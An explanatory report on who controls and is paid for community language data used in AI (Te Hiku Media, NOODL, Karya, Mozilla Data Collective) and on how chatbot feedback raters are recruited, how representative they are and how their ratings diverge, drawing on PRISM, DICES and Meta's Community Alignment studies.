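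Others have adopted the licence. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) applies it to all the data its researchers collected. A New Zealand government lab uses it by default for cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. The developer of a separate Māori text-to-speech model has also decided against public release and is discussing guardianship with three tribes. A local company donated hosting and computing power for that model, but only for a year. Control over the data doesn't give guardians the money they need to keep a model running.

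In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 338 hours of Hawaiian and 1,381 hours of Māori. The Māori audio was more than four times what Te Hiku had gathered in its ten days. The Open University's *Cultural Case Study* quotes Te Hiku's objections at length. Te Hiku said that OpenAI had not explained where the recordings came from or what right it had to use them, and that governments could adapt the model to spy on Indigenous groups. It also held that only Māori should sell Māori language services, especially since non-Māori had once tried to wipe the language out. OpenAI did not respond when asked to comment for the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*.

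Not everyone with an interest in the Māori language agrees. A post on the blog of the Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru says that no person or tribe owns the language, nor do Māori as a whole, and that everyone should use it everywhere. Taiuru's own view in 2023 was nearly the opposite: "Data is like our land and natural resources." Te Hiku is accountable to five tribes in the far north, while its contributors and the language's other speakers live all over the country. It has a good claim to control the recordings people gave it, but its claim to decide who may sell Māori speech technology at all is much harder to defend.

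### What the alternatives allow and pay

The best-known general standard is the CARE principles, published in 2019 by the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network of researchers and advocates. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, data about Indigenous peoples should benefit them, and they should have authority over its use. Those who work with the data should be accountable for supporting the peoples' self-determination, and the peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first throughout. CARE was a response to the FAIR principles for scientific data (findable, accessible, interoperable, reusable), which cover how easily data can be shared but not who has power over it. CARE does not include licence terms or set payment, so a community still needs a contract to put it into practice.

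Māori data principles published in 2018 are more specific. They call for storing Māori data in New Zealand whenever possible and recording its origin and purpose. Under the principles, collective rights sometimes prevail over individual ones. This can conflict with the promise that each speaker still owns their audio, since a speaker might want to sell a recording that the group wants to withhold.

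**The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL)** sets different terms for users depending on where they are. Omino and Chijioke Okorie designed it after consulting African language communities. Users in developing countries, which the licence defines as every country the World Bank does not class as high-income, may use, change and share the data. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, adds that they must share it under the same licence and keep it within developing countries. Users elsewhere must first provide whatever benefit the dataset's owner asks for, which can be money, access to computers, training or a share in the development work. All users must credit the contributors, and the licence does not prohibit commercial use.

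By April 2026 the licence covered one dataset, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language also called Luo. People who had helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops. Because the terms depend on the user's country, a university in Portugal has to negotiate but a large AI company in China does not. Tarkowski criticises the treatment of China and says the rules on benefits need more detail and examples. The African AI lab Lelapa has written a variant called Esethu that separates users in Africa from everyone else. This removes the exception for China, but it also groups a small lab in Bangladesh with Google.

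Mozilla Data Collective lets whoever uploads a dataset set the terms of its use. It opened in November 2025 with the Common Voice recordings and let owners set a price or limit who could use their data and for what, as Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) reported. By May 2026 it was a separate British company with more than 600 datasets from over 190 organisations, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2026). Uploaders can now choose to approve each request before anyone downloads their data. They keep the whole licence fee, and the buyer pays an extra 5 per cent.

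Payments had not yet started in May. Pangeanic, a company that sells language data, has since announced that it is taking part in the launch of paid datasets. The fee goes to the uploader, often an organisation, and whether the speakers get any of it depends on what that organisation has promised them. Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025) also require uploaders to settle disputes by individual arbitration and rule out class actions, which is a strange condition for data that a whole group may own.

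TIME reported in July 2023 that **Karya** directly paid workers in rural India at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the minimum wage, to record speech in their own languages. NDTV's *Why Manu Chopra's AI startup Karya pays Rs 450 an hour* gave about the same rate in February 2026. When Karya resells a dataset, it is supposed to divide all the revenue among the people who made it, in proportion to the hours they worked. The workers' ownership is mainly a claim on revenue, because Karya chooses the clients.

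By July 2023, Karya had paid $116,000 in royalties to around 4,000 workers, or about $29 each. Its wages up to then averaged about $27 for each of its 30,000 workers, so royalties could double what a person earned. Such royalties are unusual in the industry. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 public data deals and found that the documented royalties to creators rounded to zero.

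Karya says that workers own their data and earn royalties whenever it is used, but it is hard to tell how much it has paid in royalties. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) puts total wages at $3.2 million, and its website gives $4.42 million as of July 2026, but neither includes a figure for royalties. One of its largest projects, Vaani, paid about 48,000 people to record Indian dialects for a dataset that is free to the public. Free access probably helps developers who could not have paid for the data, but it leaves little resale revenue to share with workers.

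### Enforcing the terms

A community has the most control over its data before anyone else has a copy. Te Hiku has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its recordings, and it didn't have to go to court to do so. A company that scrapes the web doesn't ask permission, so to enforce its terms the community has to discover that the company used its data, show that the company broke a contract or infringed a legal right, and obtain a remedy that affects the trained model.

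Communities have difficulty discovering who has used their data because developers rarely publish their sources. OpenAI disclosed how many hours of Māori recordings it had used but not whose they were. Contracts also bind only those who accept them. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* bind people who register or download a dataset, so the platform knows whom to pursue, but they are much less useful against someone who finds a copy elsewhere. Michael Running Wolf, who founded the non-profit Indigenous in AI, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that companies have no legal obligation to compensate communities for their data. Federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations but not outside them. In India, Karya's co-founder Vivek Seshadri said in Marketplace's *How one company hopes to alleviate poverty in India with “ethical data”*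 (2023) that no legal framework existed for data made to train AI.

Copyright has produced large payments, but mostly for people outside the communities discussed here. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had legally acquired, but could not download and keep pirated copies, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains. Anthropic then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. The settlement covers only listed works, which had to be registered with the US Copyright Office in time, as *Anthropic motion for final approval* (2026) shows. A radio station's unregistered recordings would not have qualified. Copyright also protects particular recordings and texts, not a language. The law on training is still unsettled, and National Law Review notes that a similar case against Meta was continuing in 2026.

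Even a successful claim may not change the model. In *Māori language governance & removal* (mmitchell), a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user asked for new versions of Whisper trained without Māori. The person who replied said that only OpenAI could retrain it, because only OpenAI had the training data, and suggested a workaround. Whisper first predicts the language of the audio, and a user can set the probability of Māori to zero so that it never produces a Māori transcript. This blocks the output only on that user's copy and doesn't remove anything the model learned. OpenAI had also released the models for download, so a retrained version would not replace the copies people already had. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku made the more modest request to know what data OpenAI had used, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it.

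The Mozilla Data Collective relies on automated checks, lawyers in several countries, takedown procedures and users who report copies they find. Its head told Entrepreneur's *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?* that these measures don't eliminate the risk of bad actors. NOODL needs even more monitoring, because somebody has to check where each user is and whether the promised benefit arrived. This work would be a heavy burden for a university group with one dataset, while a large platform can spread it over hundreds.

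### Consent to unknown uses

People also agree to share their data before anyone knows all the ways it will be used. Many Common Voice contributors recorded sentences before chatbots became popular. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that communities later began to ask who benefits when large AI companies use open data. Some still wanted fully open licences, and others wanted more transparency, control or payment. Contributors who change their minds can stop recording, but they can't take back publicly released data that others have already copied.

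Explaining the technology better helps only up to a point. The Karya workers whom TIME met in Karnataka had a limited understanding of AI, and Karya found it worked best to tell them they were "teaching the computer to speak Kannada". That description was accurate for the tuberculosis information service they were recording for. But Karya also planned to offer the same recordings to AI companies that wanted Kannada speech for other purposes, and neither Karya nor the workers could have listed all of those purposes.

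Te Hiku's contributors instead agreed to a guardian who would judge later requests for them. This seems more realistic than asking a speaker to foresee every use. But it depends on the guardian staying trustworthy, particularly because Te Hiku calls its terms a "living license" that will change as necessary. The Mozilla Data Collective's approval system also lets the uploader decide on each new request, but the uploader can judge only the applicant's stated purpose. Once the applicant has trained a model, the applicant's customers may use it for purposes the uploader never approved.

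## Who the raters are and whom they represent

A guardian can look after only the people a project has reached. Chatbot feedback has a similar limit, because a developer trains the model on the opinions of the raters it recruited and then offers it to everyone. Whether those raters can represent everyone else depends first on where the developer looked for them.

### Where recruiters look

A crowdworking platform registers people to do short online tasks for pay. AI researchers mostly use Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which caters to academics. A researcher posts a task, limits who can take it by criteria such as country of residence, and often gets hundreds of answers within a day.

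A survey panel is a group of people whom a polling organisation has signed up to take repeated surveys. For the most careful panels, the organisation picks postal addresses at random, and some organisations lend a tablet to households without internet access. Opt-in panels accept anyone who volunteers, so they have much the same weaknesses as a crowdworking platform. Researchers can also recruit through a charity, union or other organisation that already knows the people they want to reach.

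*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how 37 AI projects found their participants. Organisations, including universities, employers, online communities and charities, helped with recruitment in 22 projects. Seventeen used crowdworking platforms, websites or other media, including posters at bus stops. Ten relied on personal networks and six on events, and many projects combined several of these methods. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects, and participants did so in only five. The figures don't measure how common each method is in the field, because Kim and colleagues chose projects for variety and stopped when they found no new kinds of recruitment. Twenty of the 37 projects had not fully documented how they recruited, so it is hard for others to tell whom those projects missed.

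Organisations can reach people who would never register with Prolific, but persuading organisations to collaborate is hard. Kim and colleagues interviewed five researchers, all of whom relied heavily on people they already knew. One described a colleague who emailed dozens of local non-profits without securing a single collaboration. Another blamed mistrust, saying that researchers work "in the wake of whatever the university that you work at has done" to a community. This researcher avoided relying on friendly contacts because "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". A third had left out one group because the extra approvals might have taken years, and later thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. That is probably right if the aim is to discover problems, since one person can report a fault that nobody on the team had imagined,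 but such a sample is no use for estimating how many people share a view.

### Who drops out on the way

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) made an unusual effort to recruit varied raters for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk with 21 language models and rate the answers, although they still lost participants at every stage.

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study had to speak English and have an internet connection and a Prolific account. Outside Britain and the United States, most Prolific workers lived in Europe or North America. The researchers set up 33 separate country studies to correct for this skew, but could do so only in countries where Prolific had more than one eligible worker.

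Kirk and colleagues did not require participants to have any experience with language models, but only 10 per cent were completely unfamiliar with them, and 84 per cent had used one, either directly or inside another product. People who sign up for online tasks are more likely to have come across the technology, and people who haven't may well want different things from it. The task paid £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so participants earned about £10.50. That is more attractive to a student with free time than to a surgeon or a parent with two jobs. The final sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

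Quality checks then remove more people. For the safety ratings in *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 raters in the United States and discarded the work of 19, for example because they had finished suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. Their before-and-after figures show that the check removed 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women. The men may have been less careful, but a rule against fast work can also exclude someone who reads quickly and has firm opinions.

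Working through organisations doesn't avoid these losses. Samiksha took advice from Indian health organisations, but its young, well-educated question writers were not typical of the patients those organisations serve.

### What sample size can and cannot fix

Pollsters describe the uncertainty that comes from asking only some people as a margin of error. For a share p among n people picked at random, the usual 95 per cent margin is:

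margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a pollster drew many random samples, the true share would fall within the margin of error of the result about 95 times in 100. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, at about 3 points for a sample of 1,002 people and 14 points for a subgroup of 50. If the result for that subgroup is 50 per cent, the true share could easily be 40 or 60. The margin on the difference between two subgroups of 50 is about 20 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many people.

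A national sample can therefore describe the whole country quite well and still be nearly useless for describing a small minority. DICES aimed instead for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups. This makes the groups easier to compare, but a simple average over all the raters no longer describes the American public, because small groups count for more than their share of the population.

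The formula also assumes random selection, which no crowdworking platform offers. Organisers try to compensate by matching the sample to a census. Suppose that 40 per cent of a country's adults want chatbots to refuse medical questions, but only 20 per cent of people who do paid online tasks agree, whatever their age or gender. A sample of 1,002 such workers could match the census exactly on age and gender and still produce an estimate close to 20 per cent. Its margin of error would be 2.5 points, even though the estimate would be about 20 points too low.

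Matching on age and gender works only if, within each age and gender group, the people who take part think like those who don't. Adding traits closer to people's values, such as religion or past vote, should help, but each added trait splits the sample further. The 12 groups in DICES had about ten people each, and dividing them by gender as well would leave about five in each. For PRISM, Prolific could match samples on age, ethnicity and gender only in Britain and the United States, and it needed at least 300 people in each country. Even then, Kirk and colleagues found the samples differed somewhat from recent census figures.

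### When some people choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues used their ratings to simulate what happens if the wrong people choose a model.

1. They drew a small group from the census-matched American sample. Sometimes it was a random 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, and sometimes it was 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 or over.
2. The model with the group's highest average rating became the model for everybody.
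3. They measured how well this choice suited the whole sample, and then how well it suited people unlike the choosers, such as everyone who was not a man. One measure was the model's average rating. The other was how often people had rated it top among the models they saw side by side, usually four.
4. They repeated the draw many times for each kind of group, and did the same with the British sample.

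Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less, and groups drawn from one part of the population tended to make poorer choices for everyone else. A group of 100 white people chose slightly better for the American sample as a whole than 100 people drawn from all groups, but its choices left non-white participants worse off. The overall gain probably arose because white people were the majority, so sampling only them gave a steadier estimate of what the majority wanted. An organiser who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that leaving out minorities improved the result.

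No model suited most people. American participants chose the most popular one 45 per cent of the time when it appeared beside three others picked at random, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. The exact figure is specific to the 2023 models, which were instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer. Better models might please more people, but people would still disagree about what makes a good answer to a question on abortion.

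### Does background predict ratings?

Recruiting by demographic group makes sense only if people from different groups judge differently. Some of the clearest evidence that they do comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Technical University of Munich. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, and each rated five answers on five qualities. All the prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training, so many were likely to offend someone.

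| Quality rated | Differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men 18% lower than women |
| Stereotypical bias | Men 20.9% lower than women |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives 27.9% higher than liberals; Black raters 58% higher than white raters |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives 27% higher than liberals; Black raters 44% higher than white raters |
| Helpfulness | People aged 51–60 40.6% lower than those aged 18–30 |

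These percentages make the differences between groups look larger than they are. They come from a regression on a five-point scale, a method that normally describes the odds of giving a higher rating. If the percentages are changes in odds, then when half of the women rated an answer as toxic, about 45 per cent of the men would too. Ali and colleagues also tested gender, age, politics and ethnicity against each of the five qualities, and found a detectable effect in only seven of the 20 combinations. Politics affected ratings of sensitivity and emotional awareness, but neither age nor gender did. A sample matched only on age and gender could therefore misrepresent how the population would rate both qualities.

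For the DICES dataset, 104 raters judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues report that some demographic traits influenced the ratings more than others. In-house safety experts differed from the raters more clearly, disagreeing with the majority on 34 per cent of the conversations. The experts rated 30 per cent unsafe that the majority rated safe, and the reverse happened in 4 per cent. Replacing a few experts with a varied crowd would therefore have changed many of the labels, whichever groups the crowd came from.

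In PRISM, women and non-binary participants brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. But people with different backgrounds also asked the same things. One cluster of near-identical questions about whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

### The case for looking at individuals

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran a more demanding test of background by training a language model to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text. Their data covered 2,614 American raters and five kinds of judgement, such as how polite an email was, and included the DICES ratings. They gave one version of the model only the text. They also gave a second version the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third a number that identified the rater.

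When the model had been trained on other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions a little and each rater's identifying number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number gave no further improvement. Neither helped with new raters. Their numbers could not have helped because they were new to the model, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how groups such as older women tend to judge.

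Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the gains from demographic details came mainly from raters with a combination of traits that nobody else in the test data shared. For common combinations, the details brought no consistent improvement. The model had apparently learned how these individual raters rated, because a unique combination of traits is enough to identify someone. For example, a dataset might contain only one Asian man in his sixties without a degree.

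This is strong evidence against guessing a person's opinions from four demographic facts, at least for American raters. The study did not include political views, which mattered in the Munich data. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite conflicting work from 2023 by Eve Fleisig and others, in which demographics improved predictions and rater ID numbers made them worse.

The Munich ratings themselves show how much individuals vary within a group. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

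alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how much people differ when they rate the same answer. Expected disagreement is how much they would differ if all the ratings were randomly shuffled among the answers. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

For toxicity, Ali and colleagues found an alpha of 0.38 among women and the same among men. It was 0.39 for liberals, 0.33 for conservatives, 0.35 for white raters and 0.44 for Black raters. If people could only call an answer toxic or not toxic, and used each label half the time, shuffled ratings would differ in 50 per cent of pairs. With an alpha of 0.38, two women judging the same answer would still differ 31 per cent of the time. Knowing that women on average rate answers as more toxic is therefore little help in predicting any one woman's rating. The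 small differences between the groups' alphas deserve little attention, because each answer had only about three raters and few answers can have had several from the same group.

Treating a group average as a description of each member would hide this variety. Language models used in place of survey respondents produce a similar error. They exaggerate the differences between groups and make some opinions appear nearly universal, as Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

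### How far the two sides agree

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ali and colleagues asked whether groups differ on average, while Orlikowski and colleagues asked whether group membership helps predict one person's rating. A real difference between groups, such as 50 per cent against 45, can still be almost useless for predicting an individual's rating.

The effect of raters' traits also depends on what they are rating. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of ratings of hateful, toxic or offensive language. They tested how up to 19 traits of the raters combined with more than 300 features of the texts, such as the number of slurs. In the two datasets they analysed whole, no rater trait had a clear effect by itself, but several mattered in combination. For example, hateful words raised older people's ratings of offensiveness more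 than younger people's. Age also made the most difference among strong liberals and strong conservatives, in opposite directions. In a third dataset, women appeared to react more strongly than men to slurs related to prostitution. This fits the Munich results, where every prompt was about gender and raters' gender affected their ratings of toxicity and stereotyping.

Earlier researchers had found that raters' backgrounds did matter in one of these datasets, a collection of Reddit comments. Maurer and colleagues think the difference may come from their method, which accounts for some raters being harsher than others. Otherwise, 50 ratings by one harsh woman can look like 50 separate pieces of evidence about women. Ali and colleagues also accounted for this and still found group differences, but they had 1,095 raters, compared with 262 for the Reddit comments. The number of raters limits what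 a study can detect about groups, however many ratings each person gives. Maurer and colleagues also used a method that shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so they may have missed some weak ones.

Some apparent differences between groups arise because, by chance, the groups rated different texts. Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu raters seemed to judge texts full of slang and misspellings as less hateful, and attributed this to more of them having received such texts by chance. They also split the raters of one large dataset into two halves with similar backgrounds, and only about half of the effects appeared in both. Attitudes were often more informative than demographics. For example, people who thought it important to protect the vulnerable rated differently in both halves. In another dataset, the best predictor of toxicity ratings was whether the rater wanted the comment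 removed, although that is nearly the same question as whether the comment is toxic.

On this evidence, background has a modest effect on average and a stronger one for some material, but individuals within any group differ far more than the group averages do. Even a modest effect can change what a model learns. If 52 per cent of women and 47 per cent of men prefer answer A, a majority vote picks A among women and B among men, though nearly half of each group disagrees. It is therefore worth recruiting from every group concerned, but one or two members can't represent the rest. Maurer and colleagues suggest concentrating the effort where it matters, for instance by having many women of different backgrounds rate texts that contain slurs aimed at women.

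### When a chatbot fills in the answers

All this assumes that the person who signed up is the one giving the answers. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completed surveys by itself, and argued that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that such warnings were overstated and mixed up separate risks. One member of the group works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

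Published estimates of how often AI is used to answer online surveys range from 0 to 35 per cent, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). The paper studied Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada and found that AI-assisted submissions were rare and came largely from a few workers, but that the people who set the tasks routinely approved these submissions. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6 per cent of about 1,200 Prolific participants admitted to using AI to produce or choose answers, and 73 per cent said they had not used it at all.

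However, workers' own admissions are a poor guide to how many of them use AI. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) recorded participants' typing and pasting during a short survey about drones. They suspected 8 per cent of the Prolific participants of using AI, and all of them had denied it. On Mechanical Turk, where ImageNet's makers had found their workers, they suspected 83.7 per cent. Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure represents four people, and another sample could easily have produced two or eight. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance.

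The suspected AI answers were also more alike. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other participants did, and most of them chose a relative, a friend or a performer. A request for deletion appeared in 30 per cent of the human answers about how drone operators should handle their data, but in 11 per cent of the suspected AI answers. A developer who pays for varied human opinions could end up training a model on an existing chatbot's typical answers.

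Efforts to stop participants from using AI work only partly. None of the 50 Prolific workers whom Xu and Malkin asked not to use AI appeared to do so. When the researchers blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell, but 29 per cent of participants gave useless replies such as "yes" to open questions. Dishonest respondents were a problem before chatbots. Mercer (2026) found in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that removing them generally improves the data, but that no single method does so reliably.

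In rating work, the concentration of cheating among a few people may matter more than the average rate. PRISM asked every participant for the same number of conversations, which limited the damage any one cheat could do. If a commercial project lets its busiest raters do thousands of tasks, a handful of cheats could supply a large share of its data.

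## Asking people to compare model answers

What a project learns from people depends on the task it gives them. A single comparison doesn't show how strongly someone preferred one answer, or why. Kirk and colleagues recorded both for PRISM.

### One participant's route through PRISM

1. The participant reads a short introduction to language models and fills in a survey. It asks for age, education and similar details, and lets people describe their ethnicity, religion and values in their own words.
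2. The participant writes instructions for an imaginary AI, covering how it should always behave and what it should avoid. Sliders then record how much the participant cares about qualities such as accuracy and creativity.
3. The participant picks one of three kinds of conversation: about anything at all, about something that reflects their values, or about something that divides their community. They choose the topic and write the opening message.
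4. Up to four different models reply. The participant rates each answer with a slider that runs from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software saves the position as a score from 1 to 100 but never displays the number.
5. The model with the highest score carries on the conversation for at least one more turn, now offering two answers each time.
6. Afterwards the participant rates possible reasons for choosing that model, and writes a few sentences about what was good, bad or missing.

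Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold six conversations, two of each kind. The 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with the 21 models and scored 68,371 answers. About a third of the participants returned for a later study, *PRISM-X* (2026).

### What the design gains and loses

The slider records how strongly people feel. Scores of 90 and 20 show a much stronger preference than scores of 61 and 60, but an ordinary comparison would record the same result for both pairs. A developer can also turn scores into a ranking later, but can't recover scores from a ranking. However, one person's 60 may be another person's 80, and placing four sliders takes more thought than choosing a favourite. Hiding the numbers discourages people from basing each score on the last one, but it doesn't make different people's scores comparable. Kirk and colleagues wrote that, in hindsight, it might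 have been better to ask for a ranking as well.

Letting participants choose their topics brought in subjects such as abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, on which people were likely to disagree. It also meant that hardly any two participants rated the same answers. If a Chilean and a Canadian score a model differently, they may have different tastes or may just have asked it different things. Topic had a considerable effect on the ratings. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where participants could discuss anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

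InstructGPT's labellers followed OpenAI's instructions, but PRISM gave its participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Their scores therefore reflect their own opinions rather than their reading of an employer's rules. But without guidelines, nobody can call a score mistaken, even when it rewards a false statement. Kirk and colleagues warn that raters may judge accuracy badly and be swayed by formatting and first impressions. Answers containing phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" scored lower than others, and outright refusals scored even lower. Together, the features of this kind that they measured explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

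Letting the favourite model continue makes the conversation more natural, but it gives people a reason to score dishonestly. Someone who finds an offensive model entertaining might give it the top score just to keep talking to it, and Kirk and colleagues could not rule this out.

Combining a survey with live conversations shows whether people choose what they say they want. In the survey, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about how important it was for a model to reflect their values, which averaged 54. These survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons people gave after a real conversation. A developer who trained one model on participants' general statements and another on their ratings could therefore get two rather different models.

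### When nobody offers the right answer

PRISM's participants could choose their topics but could score only what the 21 models wrote. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, illustrates the problem with the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith for comfort, while others would prefer a secular one, for example that healing takes time. If all four answers are secular, a religious participant can only choose between them on other grounds, such as warmth or length. The reward model then learns about warmth or length but nothing about religion, however many religious people the project recruits.

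Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by comparing what people choose with what models write. They used the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and also on race in the United States. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as a travel question or a request for help talking to one's mother, and picked the best of four answers to each.

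The researchers had selected three of the four answers to differ in values. Most sets varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll:

- **Traditional against secular-rational values.** Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties and respect for authority. Secular-rational values emphasise reason and individual autonomy.
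- **Survival against self-expression values.** Survival values put economic and physical security first and go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values include tolerance, gender equality and a say in public decisions.

A secular-rational or self-expression answer counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional or survival one as 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. Opinions varied widely within each of the five countries but little between them. The averages don't separate people who alternated between secular and traditional answers from people who always chose the balanced answer, since both score 0.5.

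The 21 models, which included commercial systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then answered the same requests in their own words. In English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues counted a person's preferences as matched if they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension. By this measure, the models matched only 41 per cent of the human preference scores. The other 59 per cent leaned further towards tradition, survival or both than any model did. Some models moved in that direction when they answered in Hindi.

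The fourth answer on the screen was Llama 3.3's default, and people often preferred it. Indians picked this answer from Meta's model 35 per cent of the time, Brazilians 45, the French 51, Italians 53 and Americans 61, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choice. The main analysis leaves these choices out, so it doesn't show that 59 per cent of people dislike what chatbots write. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that the default answer usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values too, so including it would have given those values two places out of four. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion removes more than half of the American choices. When they put the choices back, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but remained balanced between traditional and secular. The evidence that models neglect traditional values is therefore stronger than the evidence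 that they neglect survival values.

An AI judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4o classified the models' answers. It matched the researchers' own labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the language and the dimension. Random mistakes would tend to pull a model's average towards the middle, so they are unlikely to explain why 21 models leaned the same way. A consistent bias towards classifying answers as secular could explain part of that lean.

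### Answers made to differ

Developers usually get several answers by running a model repeatedly on the same prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words. Each run is independent of the others, so the answers tend to differ in wording and share the same values. In the Meta study, only 15 per cent of four-answer sets produced this way contained a traditional answer, and 30 per cent contained a survival one. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability p on each run, the chance of getting at least one in four runs is:

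1 − (1 − p)^4

For this to equal 15 per cent, p must be about 4 per cent. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 answers to have a 60 per cent chance of including a traditional one, and nobody will read 23 replies to one question. (The calculation assumes that p is the same for every request and model, which is a simplification.)

Negatively correlated sampling makes an answer less likely if the set already contains a similar one. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking one model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". For the grieving user, a secular first answer would make a religious one more likely among the other three. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival answer from 30 to 53 per cent, although the instruction named neither value. The models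 could evidently write such answers but rarely did by default.

The researchers then tested whether a model could learn more from these sets. They paired opening messages from PRISM with three different collections of answers. An AI judge simulated a rater who always favoured one value, for instance by choosing the more traditional answer, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. The table shows how often the same judge found the retrained model expressed the value better than the original. A result of 50 per cent means training made no difference. These figures are for the larger model after direct preference optimisation.

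| Value the judge preferred | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's own answers from 21 models | Negatively correlated answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Drawing answers from 21 models hardly helped, but asking one model for varied answers helped a lot. Using the same judge for training and scoring is reasonable here, because the test is whether the model can learn a perfectly consistent rater's preference at all. It can't show how much real people, who are less consistent, would gain. There is an exception to the improvement that Zhang and colleagues describe as universal. When they showed the smaller model ten examples of survival-minded choices without retraining it, it did worse with the negatively correlated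 answers (42.8 per cent) than with PRISM's (49.4 per cent).

People can still choose only from answers a model can generate, and religious comfort written by a model may sound false to a believer. *CommunityBench* (2026) avoids this by taking its answers from Reddit comments. It selects comments that differ in popularity and emotional tone, and rejects any that are too similar in meaning. These comments have their own bias, since they come only from Reddit users.

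### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators. The annotators were in the same five countries as the survey respondents but were a different group. In the first turn of a conversation, they chose among three negatively correlated answers and one default answer. In later turns, they chose among four negatively correlated answers. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators explained their choice in 44 per cent of cases.

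The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see directly how people disagree about the same answers. This is rarely possible with PRISM because its participants wrote their own prompts. *MixDPO* (2026) uses both datasets to test a training method that accounts for differences in how strong people's preferences are.

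However, the shared prompts are less sensitive than PRISM's. Meta had Llama draft them and instructed it to avoid politics, human rights, physical health, and mental or emotional health, among other subjects. That instruction would probably have excluded the grieving user's message. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but usually nobody else judged the same answers.

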